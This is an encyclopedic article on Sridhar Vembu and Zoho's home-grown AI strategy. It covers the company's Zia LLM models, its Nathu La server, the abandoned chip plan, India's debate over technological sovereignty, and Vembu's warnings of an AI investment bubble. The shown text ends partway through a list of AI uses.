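# Sridhar Vembu and Zoho's home-grown AI strategy in India

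## Sridhar Vembu, Zoho and the case for building technology in India

Sridhar Vembu (born 1968) is an Indian engineer and businessman who co-founded Zoho Corporation, a maker of online business software such as email, accounting and customer-management programs. He ran the company as chief executive for more than twenty years and became its chief scientist in January 2025. He posts often on X about technology policy. He wants India to build its own technology, is wary of the current scale of investment in artificial intelligence (AI), and expects AI to take over a good deal of computer work.

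Vembu comes from a village in Thanjavur district, in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. He studied electrical engineering at IIT Madras, one of India's elite public engineering institutes, and then earned a doctorate at Princeton. His 1994 thesis was in information theory, the mathematics of how far data can be compressed and how reliably a noisy channel can carry it. He worked as a wireless engineer at Qualcomm in San Diego before founding AdventNet in 1996 with two of his brothers and other partners. AdventNet sold software to makers of network equipment. It later moved into business applications and was renamed Zoho in 2009.

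The company put some of its offices in villages and small towns, including Mathalamparai in Tamil Nadu's Tenkasi district, and Vembu moved to the district from California in 2019. Since 2004 it has run Zoho Schools, which teach rural students to write software as an alternative to university. Zoho says 15 to 20 per cent of its engineers have no college degree. In an interview quoted in Constellation Research's *Zoho CEO Sridhar Vembu steps back, becomes Chief Scientist*, he said Zoho cannot expect new hires to be productive in two weeks because "first we have to nurture the talent". He makes much the same argument about India as a whole.

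### Size and ownership

Zoho's revenue rose 17.8 per cent to ₹12,313 crore (a crore is ten million), or about US$1.5 billion, in the financial year to March 2025, according to company filings reported in Digital Terminal's *Zoho Hits Historic ₹12000 Crore Revenue Milestone in FY25*. Net profit fell from ₹3,299 crore to ₹3,191 crore (about US$380 million) because spending grew by 30.5 per cent. The company said its revenue grew 20 per cent in the calendar year 2025 and that it had more than 19,000 employees, a million paying customers and 150 million users, according to Lagonsin's *Zoho tops one million paying customers in 30th year* (2026).

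Zoho is private and has grown without outside investors. It doesn't have to explain a fall in profit to public shareholders, as a listed company does, or give backers a way to cash out, as a venture-funded start-up does. It can therefore spend its profits on research that may produce nothing saleable for years, though the research budget is limited by what the business can fund. In October 2026, with AI-related costs rising, Vembu announced that Zoho would cut its marketing budget and skip the usual pay increase for the year, as IANS reported in *Zoho freezes pay hikes as AI-driven costs rise dramatically* (2026).

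### The change of roles in January 2025

On 27 January 2025 Vembu announced on X that he would step down as chief executive. According to his post, as reproduced in Rediff's *Zoho Corp CEO Steps Down to Focus on R&D*, he thought "various challenges and opportunities facing us, including recent major developments in AI" called for his full time on research and development. He also cited his personal work on rural development. He added that Zoho's future depended entirely on "how well we navigate the R&D challenge", and that he was happy to return to hands-on technical work.

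His co-founder Shailesh Kumar Davey became group chief executive. Another co-founder, Tony Thomas, took charge of Zoho US. Rajesh Ganesan took charge of the ManageEngine division, which sells software for running corporate IT systems, and Mani Vembu, Sridhar's brother, took charge of the Zoho.com division, which sells the business applications.

Mani Vembu is chief executive of the Zoho division and Davey of its parent corporation, but some press reports call Mani Vembu the head of the whole company. Thaker (2025), in *We're not Chasing the AI Hype*, an interview for Forbes India, introduced him as "Zoho's new CEO" who had taken over from his brother, and Entrepreneur quoted him in July 2025 as "CEO, Zoho". The confusion probably arises because the corporation and its best-known division are both called "Zoho", and because division heads also use the title of CEO. Kennedy, for example, gave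 it to Ganesan in *Leadership lessons from ManageEngine CEO*.

Before becoming CEO, Davey was vice president of engineering, according to Founding Fuel's *Zoho's new CEO, same grounded playbook*. StartupPedia reported that, a month into the job, he compared himself to the cricketer Rahul Dravid, a patient batsman, and Sridhar Vembu to the more aggressive Virender Sehwag. It also reported his promise to keep growth "slow and steady" and to make long-term bets on technology. In a later interview, The Federal's *Zoho Corp puts customer-facing talent ahead of developers in hiring*, he said his plan for the company included AI, larger customers and continued investment in rural India. These plans are consistent with Vembu's approach. Vembu works with a team of 40 from a village in Tenkasi district, according to a Fortune India profile on Magzter. He aims to increase programmers' productivity tenfold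 while keeping software reliable and secure.

### Some terms

AI here mostly means large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. People use them to write, summarise, code and carry out tasks on a computer. A rough measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers it contains. In July 2025 Zoho announced three models it had trained itself, under the name Zia LLM. They are far smaller than the largest models, with between 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters, according to Business Today's *Zoho's 20 mn AI bet* (2025).

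During training, a model reads text, predicts what comes next, and adjusts its parameters slightly after each prediction. Inference is running the finished model for users. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs money every time someone asks a question. Models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one, and sellers usually charge by the token. Both training and inference run on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them.

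A digital service rests on a set of layers called a technology stack. Chips and the machines that make them are at the bottom, followed by servers and system software, then models, and finally the applications that people see. A company or a country can be strong in one layer and depend on foreign suppliers for all the others. Zoho began with applications and has moved some way down the stack, developing its own models and designing a server called Nathu La.

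### The argument for technological sovereignty

Well before the events of 2026, Vembu was arguing for technological sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to make and run important technology without depending on foreign suppliers. In April 2025, when the commerce minister Piyush Goyal criticised the direction of Indian start-ups, Vembu took the remarks as a challenge to engineers and told them to get to work on harder technology (IANS, *Roll up your sleeves*). That autumn he called the restrictions on GPU sales a form of "weaponisation", as Storyboard18 reported in *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu champions Swadeshi tech* ("swadeshi" means made in one's own country). He has also compared the large American technology firms to the East India Company, the British trading company that came to rule much of India. Outlook Business' *Sridhar Vembu Revives East India Company Analogy* covers one such comparison,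 prompted by Alphabet, Google's parent, borrowing $32 billion within 24 hours.

Vembu gained a concrete example for his case in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He described this as a cut-off for "everyone outside America". The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (NewKerala, *US AI Export Curbs Show Tech Is the Ultimate Weapon*, 2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the company attributed the order to a misunderstanding. Access returned in early July, after 19 days, according to Sahdev (*The supercomputer India borrowed from Japan*, 2026).

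Vembu concluded that "globalization is dead" and that India must find its own way. His more modest practical advice, according to Business Today's *'Ultimate weapon...'* (2026), was that Indian organisations should move to smaller models, including open ones from India and China, because "why pay money to people who don't even want to sell to you?" The developer of an open model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. A foreign government can block later versions, but it cannot easily take back a copy already running in India. The advice therefore makes sense as protection against losing access, even though Chinese models are as foreign as American ones.

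Vembu thought that public funds had "far better uses" than paying for an Indian rival to the largest models. He put the cost of entering that race at well over $100 billion, and doubted that India could get the GPUs even if it had the money. Zoho's annual profit would cover less than half of one per cent of that sum. He said Zoho was pursuing cheaper lines of research, but gave no details and asked for patience. This fits with the company's refusal to join the data-centre building boom, which Rediff's *Sridhar Vembu On Why Zoho Won't Chase AI Investment Bubble* (2026) reported the same month.

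Vembu made the argument most fully two days later, in a debate that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had started with a post titled "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable". The post had little to do with India. Nadella argued that success in the AI economy would depend less on individual models than on what organisations build around them, and that every company should own a "learning loop" in which its people and its AI systems improve together. In his response, reported by Kanchwala in *'India Must Focus On Building Entire Technology Stack, Not Just AI Models'*, Vembu described AI as the tip of a pyramid, with semiconductors, precision components, industrial software and specialised hardware beneath it. In his view, India makes little of any of these, and an Indian LLM would not fill those gaps.

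Vembu's position is more careful than "globalization is dead" suggests. He and Nadella agree that the model itself is not the main thing, but Nadella looks at the layers above it, where Microsoft sells its products, and Vembu looks at the layers below. Vembu's evidence was Japan, where little-known firms make essential parts for AI data centres. He wrote that most such capabilities are "not very expensive to acquire, they require time and talent", and cost much less than AI does. If he is right, the usual objection that India cannot afford self-reliance applies mainly to the top layers. Some things in the lower layers are also expensive (a leading-edge chip factory costs more than ten billion dollars), but his point seems sound for many kinds of components and industrial software.

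As a remedy, he proposes that the government assess Indian capabilities in 100 critical technology sectors every year and publish the results as rankings of companies, an idea he had already raised on 13 June. Competition and public recognition would then push firms to spend more on research. He also proposed an annual award for engineers and scientists, named after the former president and scientist Abdul Kalam. Rankings cost little and might well work where several Indian firms already compete. It is harder to see how they would help in a layer where India has no firms to rank, because the first firm would need capital and a customer, which a ranking doesn't provide.

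### Zoho in government offices

The Indian government has adopted some of Zoho's office software. In September 2025 the information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that he was moving to Zoho for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and in October the home minister, Amit Shah, said he had switched to Zoho Mail. The Hindu reported that month that the email of about 1.2 million central government employees had moved to a platform run by Zoho. Zoho also planned to connect its messaging app, Arattai, to government and banking services, according to Storyboard18.

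These moves show that an Indian supplier can replace a foreign one in the application layer, but they do not change who supplies the chips underneath. They also give Vembu a commercial interest in the argument, and he has had a voice in official circles since joining the government's National Security Advisory Board in 2021. Nadella has an interest on the other side, since Microsoft has promised to invest $17.5 billion in India by 2030, as The Week reported in *Thrilled about data centre capacity coming up in India* (2025). Zoho itself grew through open markets, and Entrepreneur listed the United States as its largest market in 2025.

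### The case against

Kumar Vembu, Sridhar's brother and a co-founder of Zoho, makes the most detailed opposing case in The Federal's *Why India should stop worrying about building an AI foundational model*. "I don't think there is any bus that we missed," he said. He argues that India could not have paid for the science while it was unproven. Now that others have done so and many of the techniques are public, building a model has become an engineering problem that takes less capital, so a latecomer has lost little by waiting. He says Indian companies have always done best in applications, and he thinks they could lead in applying AI to business software and services.

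He still accepts his brother's diagnosis. India, he said, had neglected processors, operating systems and programming languages for 40 years, and only began asking about GPUs and large models when AI arrived. But Kumar Vembu would first address education, which in his view rewards credentials over ability, and large companies' refusal to be a start-up's first customer. If the missing layers mostly need time and talent, as Sridhar Vembu holds, then schools that waste talent are the bottleneck for the 100-sector plan, and Zoho Schools are a small answer to it. The phrase "knowledge that is available in the public domain" also describes model-building much better than chip-making, where firms keep much of the know-how to themselves and governments restrict the sale of equipment.

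Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT services company Infosys, has wanted India to become the world's "use-case capital" for AI, the place that finds the most uses for it. On a visit in December 2025, Nadella similarly argued that the speed at which a technology spreads decides who wins (The Tribune's *Satya Nadella praises India Stack*). Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI, an Indian developer of language models, has warned against "technological colonisation", and Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) judged that the American order had strengthened his case. It did so only partly, because although businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost a tool overnight, those that could switch to another model or had an open one in reserve lost fairly little in 19 days. Nilekani's strategy can survive such disruptions if firms keep an alternative ready,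 as Sridhar Vembu himself recommends.

Sahdev offers a third position, that being indispensable may be better than being sovereign. His example is a July 2026 agreement under which Japan will let Indian researchers use one of its supercomputers, while India helps to relieve Japan's shortage of software engineers. Each side has something the other needs, so neither can easily cut the other off. This is perhaps the most serious challenge to the pyramid argument, because Japan, Vembu's own best example, supports it. Japanese suppliers have influence because they are very good at a few parts that others cannot easily replace, even though Japan does not own the whole stack. A country that copied Japan would concentrate on perhaps five or ten such parts, and spreading its effort over 100 sectors could work against that.

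Vembu points to Zoho's record of competing with Google in office software to answer people who think India cannot build its own technology. He blames their doubt on a "defeatist attitude" that he traces to the country's "tortured history" (Business Today's *'Defeatist attitude'*, 2025). He addressed the objection that building it takes too long when he defended Sarvam-M, a model from Raghavan's company. No Zoho product had ever been an instant hit, he wrote, and "instant success is neither necessary nor sufficient to succeed long term" (Outlook Business' *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Weighs In on Sarvam-M*).

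Patience worked for Zoho in office software, where a spreadsheet program can arrive late and still be useful. It should also suit precision components, which change slowly. It is harder to defend for language models, which can be out of date within months of release. Sarvam-M was an adaptation of an open model from the French company Mistral, an approach closer to what Kumar Vembu recommends than to building from the ground up.

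## Zoho's own models and servers

Zoho announced its Zia LLM models on 17 July 2025 at a user conference in Bengaluru. Zia is the company's name for the AI features in its products. According to Zoho (2025), it trained each of the three sizes (1.3 billion, 2.6 billion and 7 billion parameters) separately. The models extract structured data from text (such as the amount and due date on an invoice), summarise, write code, and do retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a company's documents and the model answers from the passages found. Apart from coding, these tasks require little general knowledge because the facts are in the text the model receives, so a small model is a reasonable choice for them.

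Zoho released two speech-recognition models, for English and Hindi, alongside its language models. It claimed that they were "up to 75% better" than comparable models on standard tests. *Zoho Joins Major AI Players by Launching Zia LLM* (Bellamkonda, 2025) reports that the comparison covered OpenAI's Whisper, Jivi AI and IndicConformer. The 75 per cent figure was the best of several results, so the typical advantage was smaller.

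The rest of the announcement was about agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. With Zia Agent Studio, customers describe the agent they want in plain language and give it access to more than 700 actions in Zoho's applications. Zoho also supplied over 25 ready-made agents, including one that ranks job applicants and several that check Indian identity documents. An organisation can register an agent as a "digital employee", with its own access permissions and a record that administrators can audit. Zoho opened a server for the model context protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets AI programs use other software. Agents built elsewhere can use the server to look up a customer or create a task in Zoho, so Zoho was planning from the start for customers who would use other companies' models.

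### How Zoho trained the models

Business Today reported at the launch that Zoho had spent $20 million on this work over about a year and used 256 Nvidia GPUs. Mani Vembu and Ramprakash Ramamoorthy, Zoho's director of AI research, both said that the training data was a mixture of open-source and publicly available annotated datasets and included no customer data. Zoho also mentions "proprietary datasets" on its *Zia LLM* product page, though these need not come from customers.

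According to the same page, the models follow the general design of GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020. Zoho trained them on 2 trillion to 4 trillion tokens, and the final training run for the 7-billion-parameter model took 50 days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips.

These figures are consistent with one another. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens needs about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. To finish in 50 days, each of the 128 chips would have to perform around 300 trillion operations a second, about a third of an H100's rated speed, which is normal for a well-run job. Adapting an existing model would have taken a small fraction of that computation. The figures therefore support Ramamoorthy's statement that "we didn't just fine-tune an open model".

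The final run used about 154,000 GPU-hours, which would cost less than half a million dollars at a rental price of $3 an hour. Most of the $20 million must have gone on other things, presumably hardware, staff and earlier attempts. The whole sum was about 5 per cent of Zoho's annual profit.

### Why build a model at all?

Raju Vegesna, Zoho's chief evangelist, gave several reasons for building its own models in Constellation Research's *Zoho makes big AI move with launch of Zia LLM*. Zoho expected language models to become a core part of its software and wanted to be able to keep adjusting them. "We don't like black boxes," he said. A company with its own model also pays no outside supplier each time a customer uses it, and some customers did not want to rely on third-party models. Another reason was privacy, because Zoho runs the models in its own data centres and a customer's documents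 need not go to an outside AI company.

Zoho could get much of this without training its own models. Running an open model on Zoho's own machines also keeps customers' data there, and Zoho pays the developer no fee per use. Zoho was already running Meta's Llama and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen this way. Good open models multiplied while Zoho was training its own. Constellation Research goes further and says work on Zia LLM began before open alternatives appeared. That is doubtful for Llama, since the work started within the two years before July 2025 and Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023.

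Training a model also teaches Zoho how to make one and gives it control over the model's data and future versions. Vegesna seems to have had this in mind when he said that, with the core technology, "we can play the long game". This is a respectable reason to spend $20 million, but most of the benefit comes later, and only if Zoho goes on to make better models.

### Right-sized models

Zoho uses the term "right-sized" for its policy of choosing the smallest model that does a given job well. Smaller models cost less to run partly because they need less memory. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes (GB) and a 100-billion-parameter model about 200 GB. The smaller model fits on one Nvidia H100 chip, which has 80 GB of memory, with ample room for the text it is processing. The larger one has to be spread over at least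 three H100s or run on newer chips that cost much more.

Size also affects speed. An ordinary model uses all its parameters to produce each token, and the chip has to fetch them from memory. An H100 can read 14 GB in about four thousandths of a second. Reading 200 GB takes some 14 times as much chip time. Operators use each read to answer many users at once, but the larger model still needs about 14 times as much arithmetic for every token. That difference determines whether a company that summarises millions of emails a day can include the feature in an ordinary subscription. In Telecomlive's *Zoho debuts in-house LLM and AI agents*, Mani Vembu said Zoho aimed to use efficient models to offer AI without raising prices.

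Two techniques narrow the gap. Engineers can store each parameter in half a byte, with some loss of accuracy, which would shrink a 100-billion-parameter model to 50 GB. Developers can also build a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen's 30-billion-parameter model uses about 3 billion at a time. It needs more memory than Zia's 7-billion-parameter model but less arithmetic per token, and it can store far more of what it has learned. A larger model from another developer can therefore be the right size for a task.

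### Benchmarks

Zoho claimed that its 7-billion-parameter model outperformed Llama 2 7B and matched Llama 3 8B on key benchmarks. Meta released Llama 2 7B in July 2023 and Llama 3 8B in April 2024, so by Zoho's own figures, its best model matched a free model of similar size released more than a year before Zoho's announcement. That is a creditable result for a first attempt on a modest budget. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, several times as many as Zoho used.

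By late 2026 Zoho's models were far behind the leading ones, which could complete programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The largest open models had a trillion parameters. A model at the level of Llama 3 8B can summarise a support ticket or fill in a form from an email, but it drifts off track in long tasks and often makes reasoning mistakes.

Zoho came to a similar view about its customer-support product, Zoho Desk, and in November 2025 replaced Llama 8B with Qwen 30B as the default open model there. Velantina V announced the change in *Qwen as the default open source Generative AI model for Zia*, saying it was meant to improve "intelligence, reasoning, and contextual accuracy". Llama 8B's size places it in the Llama 3 generation, the class that Zia's largest model was said to match. If Llama 8B was no longer good enough for drafting replies to customers, Zia's 7-billion-parameter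 model probably wasn't either.

### What has shipped since

At the launch, Zoho promised to make Zia LLM available to customers and begin increasing its size before the end of 2025. Bellamkonda reported that a 32-billion-parameter model was due that year. Zoho was still developing that model in June 2026, along with a 100-billion-parameter one, according to Business Today's *Zoho unveils India-designed Nathu La server* (2026). At the end of that month, Zoho's product page still listed the 7-billion-parameter model as "coming soon".

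Business Today also reported that Zoho's own language model was by then integrated across its products. Both statements can be true, since Zoho may have been running the smaller models behind built-in features, such as a button that summarises a message, while the 7-billion-parameter model was not yet in use. The web page may also have been out of date. The product page mentions "fixed, non-editable prompts", which would suit built-in features. Ramamoorthy added that over 85 per cent of customers preferred Zoho's bundled AI to connecting an outside model. This shows that customers like having AI included, but not that they prefer Zia LLM, because the bundle also contains open models that Zoho hosts.

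In May 2026, Zoho's *Platform Details* listed Qwen 14B, Qwen 30B, GLM 4.7 Flash and GLM 5 as the "in-house LLMs" available for agents. All four are open models from Chinese developers, and Zia LLM was not on the list. Zoho's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Qwen 2.5 14B under the heading of a Zoho-hosted model "powered by Zia". "In-house" can only refer to where these models run, but a customer could easily take it to mean that Zoho made them.

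Customers served from Canada, Japan or Australia also could not use Zoho-hosted models for agents, so their agents had to send data to outside suppliers. Elsewhere, Zoho gave customers a free monthly allowance, then charged $1 per million tokens for the smaller models and $3 for GLM 5. A team that used 25 million tokens on GLM 5 in a month would get 20 million free and pay $15 for the rest. Zoho had charged nothing at the 2025 launch, and Ramamoorthy had said that pricing would follow once customers saw the value.

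### Zia Chat

On 23 September 2026 Zoho launched Zia Chat, which lets employees work with all their Zoho applications through one conversation. A user can ask it to find a customer's record, turn sales data into a chart, draft an email or pass a longer job to an agent. Sridhar Vembu said the goal was to "commoditise intelligence" so customers could get work done without high token costs, according to Business Standard's *Zoho launches Zia Chat, enters vertical SaaS with seven industry apps* (2026). Early access was due within a month, initially in English.

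Zoho describes the product as "model-agnostic", meaning each organisation chooses its AI models. The launch report doesn't name the models, but Zoho's other products suggest what the options will be. Users of Agent Studio can select the hosted Qwen and GLM models, buy access to OpenAI's models through Zoho, or connect their own accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For its website chatbot, Zoho's *Bring Your Own AI* lists Zia, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and customers can also connect their own model. Since Zia Chat hands longer jobs to Zia Agents, at least those jobs can run on Chinese or American models.

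This fits Vembu's talk of commoditising intelligence. If models are interchangeable, customers will pay for the records, permissions and business rules around them, and Zoho already holds those for its customers. Nadella took a similar position in their June debate. Zoho's commercial prospects in AI may therefore depend fairly little on whether Zia LLM catches up.

### The Nathu La server

Zoho has also built its own server, Nathu La, which it unveiled on 10 June 2026 and named after a Himalayan mountain pass. A small team in Nagpur, in central India, began the work in 2020. Zoho (2026) claims that the server matches the performance of existing machines while using 12 to 18 per cent less power, and that it costs 20 to 30 per cent less to own and run over its life. Zoho did not name the machines it used for comparison. Futurum Group's *Can Zoho’s Nathu La Server Redefine Enterprise Stack Sovereignty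 and TCO* asked whether independent tests would confirm the savings. The savings are plausible, because a company that builds servers only for its own software can leave out parts it doesn't need and avoids paying a server maker's margin.

Zoho's engineers designed the main circuit board, the chassis, the power delivery, the network card and the module that manages and secures the machine. They also wrote the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. Indian contract manufacturers assemble the parts. The processor is Intel's Xeon 6, and Intel helped develop the server. "The base chip is imported, but there is a lot of deltas to it," Ramamoorthy told Business Today, meaning Zoho had added a lot around the chip.

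Zoho overstates its independence when it claims "no dependency on foreign entities" for security audits, firmware updates and licensing. Only Intel can issue updates to the code inside its processors, and an Indian auditor cannot fully inspect that code. Zoho has gained control of the firmware around the processor, so it can now fix faults there without waiting for a server maker. In a case study, Intel (2023) described Zoho's data centres as running on Intel processors, storage drives and network adapters. Zoho has since designed its own network card.

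About 1,000 Nathu La servers were running in Zoho's Indian data centres in June 2026. Vembu's post on the day, reproduced in LatestLY's *'Nathu La'* (2026), referred to data centres "around the world", which is where Zoho plans to use them. Zoho operates 20 data centres and expects to keep using servers from global manufacturers as well. It does not sell Nathu La, though Ramamoorthy said it might one day offer companies and governments a server with Zoho's software preinstalled.

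Zoho lists AI inference among the server's uses. Small models can run acceptably on an ordinary processor (the 1.3-billion-parameter model needs under 3 GB of memory), so the server suits Zoho's right-sizing policy. Training and larger models still need GPUs. According to Dell's *Zoho Corporation*, Zoho handles these with Dell servers containing Nvidia chips, Nvidia's NeMo software for developing models, and Nvidia switches to connect the machines.

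### The abandoned chip plan

Zoho has also tried to make chips. In May 2025 it suspended a $700 million plan after about a year of work, and Vembu confirmed the decision on social media, according to *Zoho suspends $700 million chipmaking plan in latest setback for India*, a Reuters story in Deccan Herald. The plan included a $400 million plant in Karnataka's Mysuru region, which the state government had approved in December 2024. Zoho had set up a subsidiary, Silectric, and made a few hires. A source told Reuters that Zoho could not find the right partner to advise on the manufacturing process. "We did not have that confidence in the tech," Vembu wrote, and said he wanted to be sure of the technology before taking taxpayers' money.

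The plant would not have ended Zoho's dependence on Nvidia or Intel. Telecomlive described the project as compound semiconductors, which are chips made from materials such as gallium nitride. Manufacturers use them mainly in power supplies and radio equipment, while GPUs and server processors are made of silicon in far more expensive factories. Zoho could not obtain the know-how even though it had money, patience and a state government's support. This counts against Vembu's view that most missing capabilities need only time and talent. Zoho was probably right to stop before spending most of the money, and Mani Vembu said a significant part of the funds would go to research and development instead.

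### What Zoho makes and what it buys

Zoho's own share of the stack is largest near the top. Kanchwala reports in *Zoho Says It Built Its Own Cloud From Scratch* that the company also wrote much of the system software in the middle, including databases, identity, messaging, search and storage, instead of renting it from Amazon or Google.

| Layer | What Zoho makes | What Zoho buys or adopts |
|---|---|---|
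| Applications and agents | More than 55 applications, Agent Studio, Zia Chat | The MCP standard |
| Models | Zia LLM, speech recognition | Open models (Qwen, GLM); access to OpenAI's models |
| System software | Databases, identity, messaging, search, storage | Nvidia's NeMo, for developing models |
| Data centres | Zoho runs its own equipment | Space from data-centre providers |
| Servers and networking | Nathu La, including its network card | Dell servers, Nvidia switches, other manufacturers' servers |
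| Chips | None | Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs |

Zoho's applications and system software can fairly be called home-grown. So can Zia LLM, in the sense that Zoho's engineers trained its models from scratch in India. But many of the AI features customers use run on models from China or the United States, and only the design of Nathu La is home-grown.

Zoho's remaining dependence on suppliers matters more where they can take back what they provide. If American companies had to stop serving India tomorrow, Zoho's customers would immediately lose access to OpenAI's models. The copies of Qwen and GLM in Zoho's data centres would keep working, as would the GPUs and Xeon processors it already owns. Zoho could carry on for some years with what it has, but it could not buy more Nvidia chips to train larger models, and it could build new Nathu La servers only until its stock of processors ran out.

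## Vembu on AGI, hype and the investment bubble

Zoho's cautious spending on models and chips reflects Vembu's view that the AI industry is spending far too much. His posts often mix three claims: that investors overvalue AI companies, that today's AI can do only a limited number of things, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is further away than its promoters think. He has described AGI as AI that is "superhuman in every dimension". Any of the three claims can be true without the others. Many internet companies were overpriced in 1999 even though the internet worked, and AI could transform industries while remaining worse than people at some tasks.

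Between early 2025 and late 2026, Vembu kept his view of the investment boom but largely gave up his doubts about what AI can do. On AGI, he mostly endorsed other people's caution without predicting when it would arrive.

### The bubble, 2025 to 2026

Vembu distrusted the AI boom before he became chief scientist. By May 2024 he had told Analytics India Magazine that he generally invests only "when the hype dies". On 24 February 2025 he saw "warning signs of the AI bubble deflating", according to Business Today's *AI bubble might be deflating* (2025). He cited a report that Microsoft had cancelled leases on American data centres and a warning from Nadella against overoptimistic projections. That November, in ANI's *AI hype is cooling off, then real value will emerge* (2025), he said AI had "shot to the moon" and was now coming down.

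Some data supported Vembu. Kahn (2025), in *Is the AI bubble about to burst?*, reported that the US Census Bureau had found AI adoption declining. But on 24 May 2026 Vembu called AI "the biggest bubble yet", and a week later he thought it even bigger than the 1999 bubble. He had twice announced that the bubble was turning and been wrong both times, and he did not revisit those announcements in his May posts. His criticism of the financing hardly changed. In August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI, Data Centre Costs Slowing IT Hiring*, he still thought it unclear whether AI companies that were borrowing to build would earn the profits they needed.

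In the November interview, Vembu said companies had committed two or three trillion dollars without enough revenue to pay for it, "leave alone profit". If $2 trillion went on equipment that lasts five years, the owners would need $400 billion a year to replace it, before paying for electricity, staff or interest. The real figure is lower because buildings and power connections last longer than chips, but it is still very large compared with what customers were paying for AI at the time. Vembu also pointed to reports that OpenAI executives had discussed a government backstop, which would make taxpayers bear some of the losses if the investment failed.

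He expects the technology to outlast the crash. He told ANI that the internet "really took off" only after the dot-com bust. He had explained the pattern in February 2025, saying that Wall Street gets tired and walks away, and "that is when the real engineers get excited". One of his examples was the optical bubble, when telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. Later owners bought much of it cheaply and used it for decades. An AI bust would probably leave less behind, because GPUs go out of date within a few years. Vembu was also glad that Zoho is private, saying that if it had been listed, its shares would have soared and then crashed.

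### The McNealy calculation

Vembu made his most specific case on 31 May 2026, in a post covered by Business Today (2026). He listed what investors were paying for each dollar of yearly sales at six companies: $20 for Nvidia, $19 for the memory-chip maker Micron, $11 for Alphabet, $10 each for Apple and Microsoft, and $7.50 for Meta. He then quoted Scott McNealy, who ran the computer maker Sun Microsystems through the dot-com boom. DT Next dates the remark to 2002, after Sun's shares had collapsed.

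McNealy's point was that a buyer who pays ten times yearly revenue, and wants the money back in ten years, needs the company to hand over all its revenue every year. It could not pay suppliers, staff or taxes. Real companies can only pay owners out of profit, so the payback time depends on the profit margin and on growth. If the price is P times current yearly revenue, the company pays out a share m of its revenue, and revenue grows at a rate g, the payback time n in years satisfies

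m × ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1) / g = P

Without growth, n is simply P divided by m.

| Price ÷ yearly revenue | Share of revenue paid out | Yearly growth | Years to payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | none | 10 |
| 10 | 20% | none | 50 |
| 10 | 20% | 25% | about 12 |
| 20 | 63% | none | about 32 |
| 20 | 63% | 25% | about 10 |

The last two rows describe Nvidia, using the 63 per cent net margin that a user called Naren cited in reply to Vembu. Naren argued that a price-to-sales ratio means little without the margin, and that McNealy had been talking about a hardware business that kept roughly 10 per cent of its revenue as profit. A dollar of Nvidia's sales yields about six times as much profit as a dollar of Sun's did, so Vembu's ratios make Nvidia look much more like Sun than it is.

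Growth matters even more than the margin. To repay a buyer in ten years, Nvidia would have to keep its margin and grow by about 24 per cent a year throughout, which would bring its revenue to about seven times the present level. If it grew 25 per cent a year for three years and then stopped growing, repayment would take about 17 years. Nvidia has recently grown much faster than 25 per cent, but a 63 per cent margin gives its customers a strong reason to design their own chips.

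In another reply, Kislay Parashar of Cosmic Labs wrote that the companies of 1999 "were burning cash" while today's "are printing cash". Many start-ups of the time were burning cash, but Sun and Cisco, which sold the equipment that internet companies ran on, made good profits in 2000. Both then lost more than 80 per cent of their market value because their customers stopped buying. Nvidia's position is rather like Cisco's. John Chambers, who ran Cisco in those years, told Fortune (2025) that there were many parallels between the internet and AI booms but also "spectacular differences", with AI moving five times as fast as the internet had. He expected a "train wreck" only for companies that cannot turn the technology into a lasting competitive advantage.

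Micron shows how hard it is to choose the right revenue figure. Its revenue had tripled in a year, so Naren put its price at about seven times the coming year's sales instead of 19 times the past year's. But memory prices rise in a shortage and fall once new factories open, so a ratio based on boom-year sales makes the shares look cheap when they are riskiest. Apple is an odd choice for the list because it has spent much less on AI data centres than the others, so its share price is poor evidence of an AI bubble.

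Overall, the calculation shows that these prices require years of fast growth. It doesn't show that the growth won't come.

### Who pays for the data centres

Business Today's *AI is the biggest investment bubble yet* (2026) reported that Vembu's post of 24 May replied to an X account called Bull Theory, which had argued that technology companies were partly financing their own sales. According to Bull Theory, Microsoft paid part of its $13 billion investment in OpenAI in credits for Microsoft's servers. OpenAI used the credits to train its models, and Microsoft recorded that use as cloud revenue. Bull Theory also claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than half of the cloud orders that Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon have signed but not yet delivered.

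Vembu did not comment on these details. Microsoft supplied real computing and got a stake in OpenAI in return, so Bull Theory goes too far in describing this as Microsoft paying itself. The danger is that the revenue lasts only as long as investors keep putting money in. Bull Theory put OpenAI's yearly cloud bill at over $60 billion and its revenue at $25 billion. If those figures are right, investors and lenders have to provide at least $35 billion a year until sales catch up.

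Borrowing has spread the risk further. NewsX reported that Alphabet borrowed $32 billion in February 2026, including $1 billion through a 100-year bond, the first from a technology company since IBM's in 1996. Alphabet can probably repay its lenders from its large advertising profits even if its data centres earn less than expected. Vembu's worry about borrowing applies much more to companies whose only business is AI, because they have no other profits to draw on.

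Zoho itself is evidence against the idea that AI demand is mostly circular. It has no investors to please, yet its AI costs in 2026 were so high that it cancelled its usual pay increase, and spending like that comes from ordinary business customers.

### What AI can do

In his post of February 2025, Vembu listed seven uses for AI that he considered real:

1. converting speech to text and back, and recognising images to confirm identity
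2. extracting information from images and PDFs
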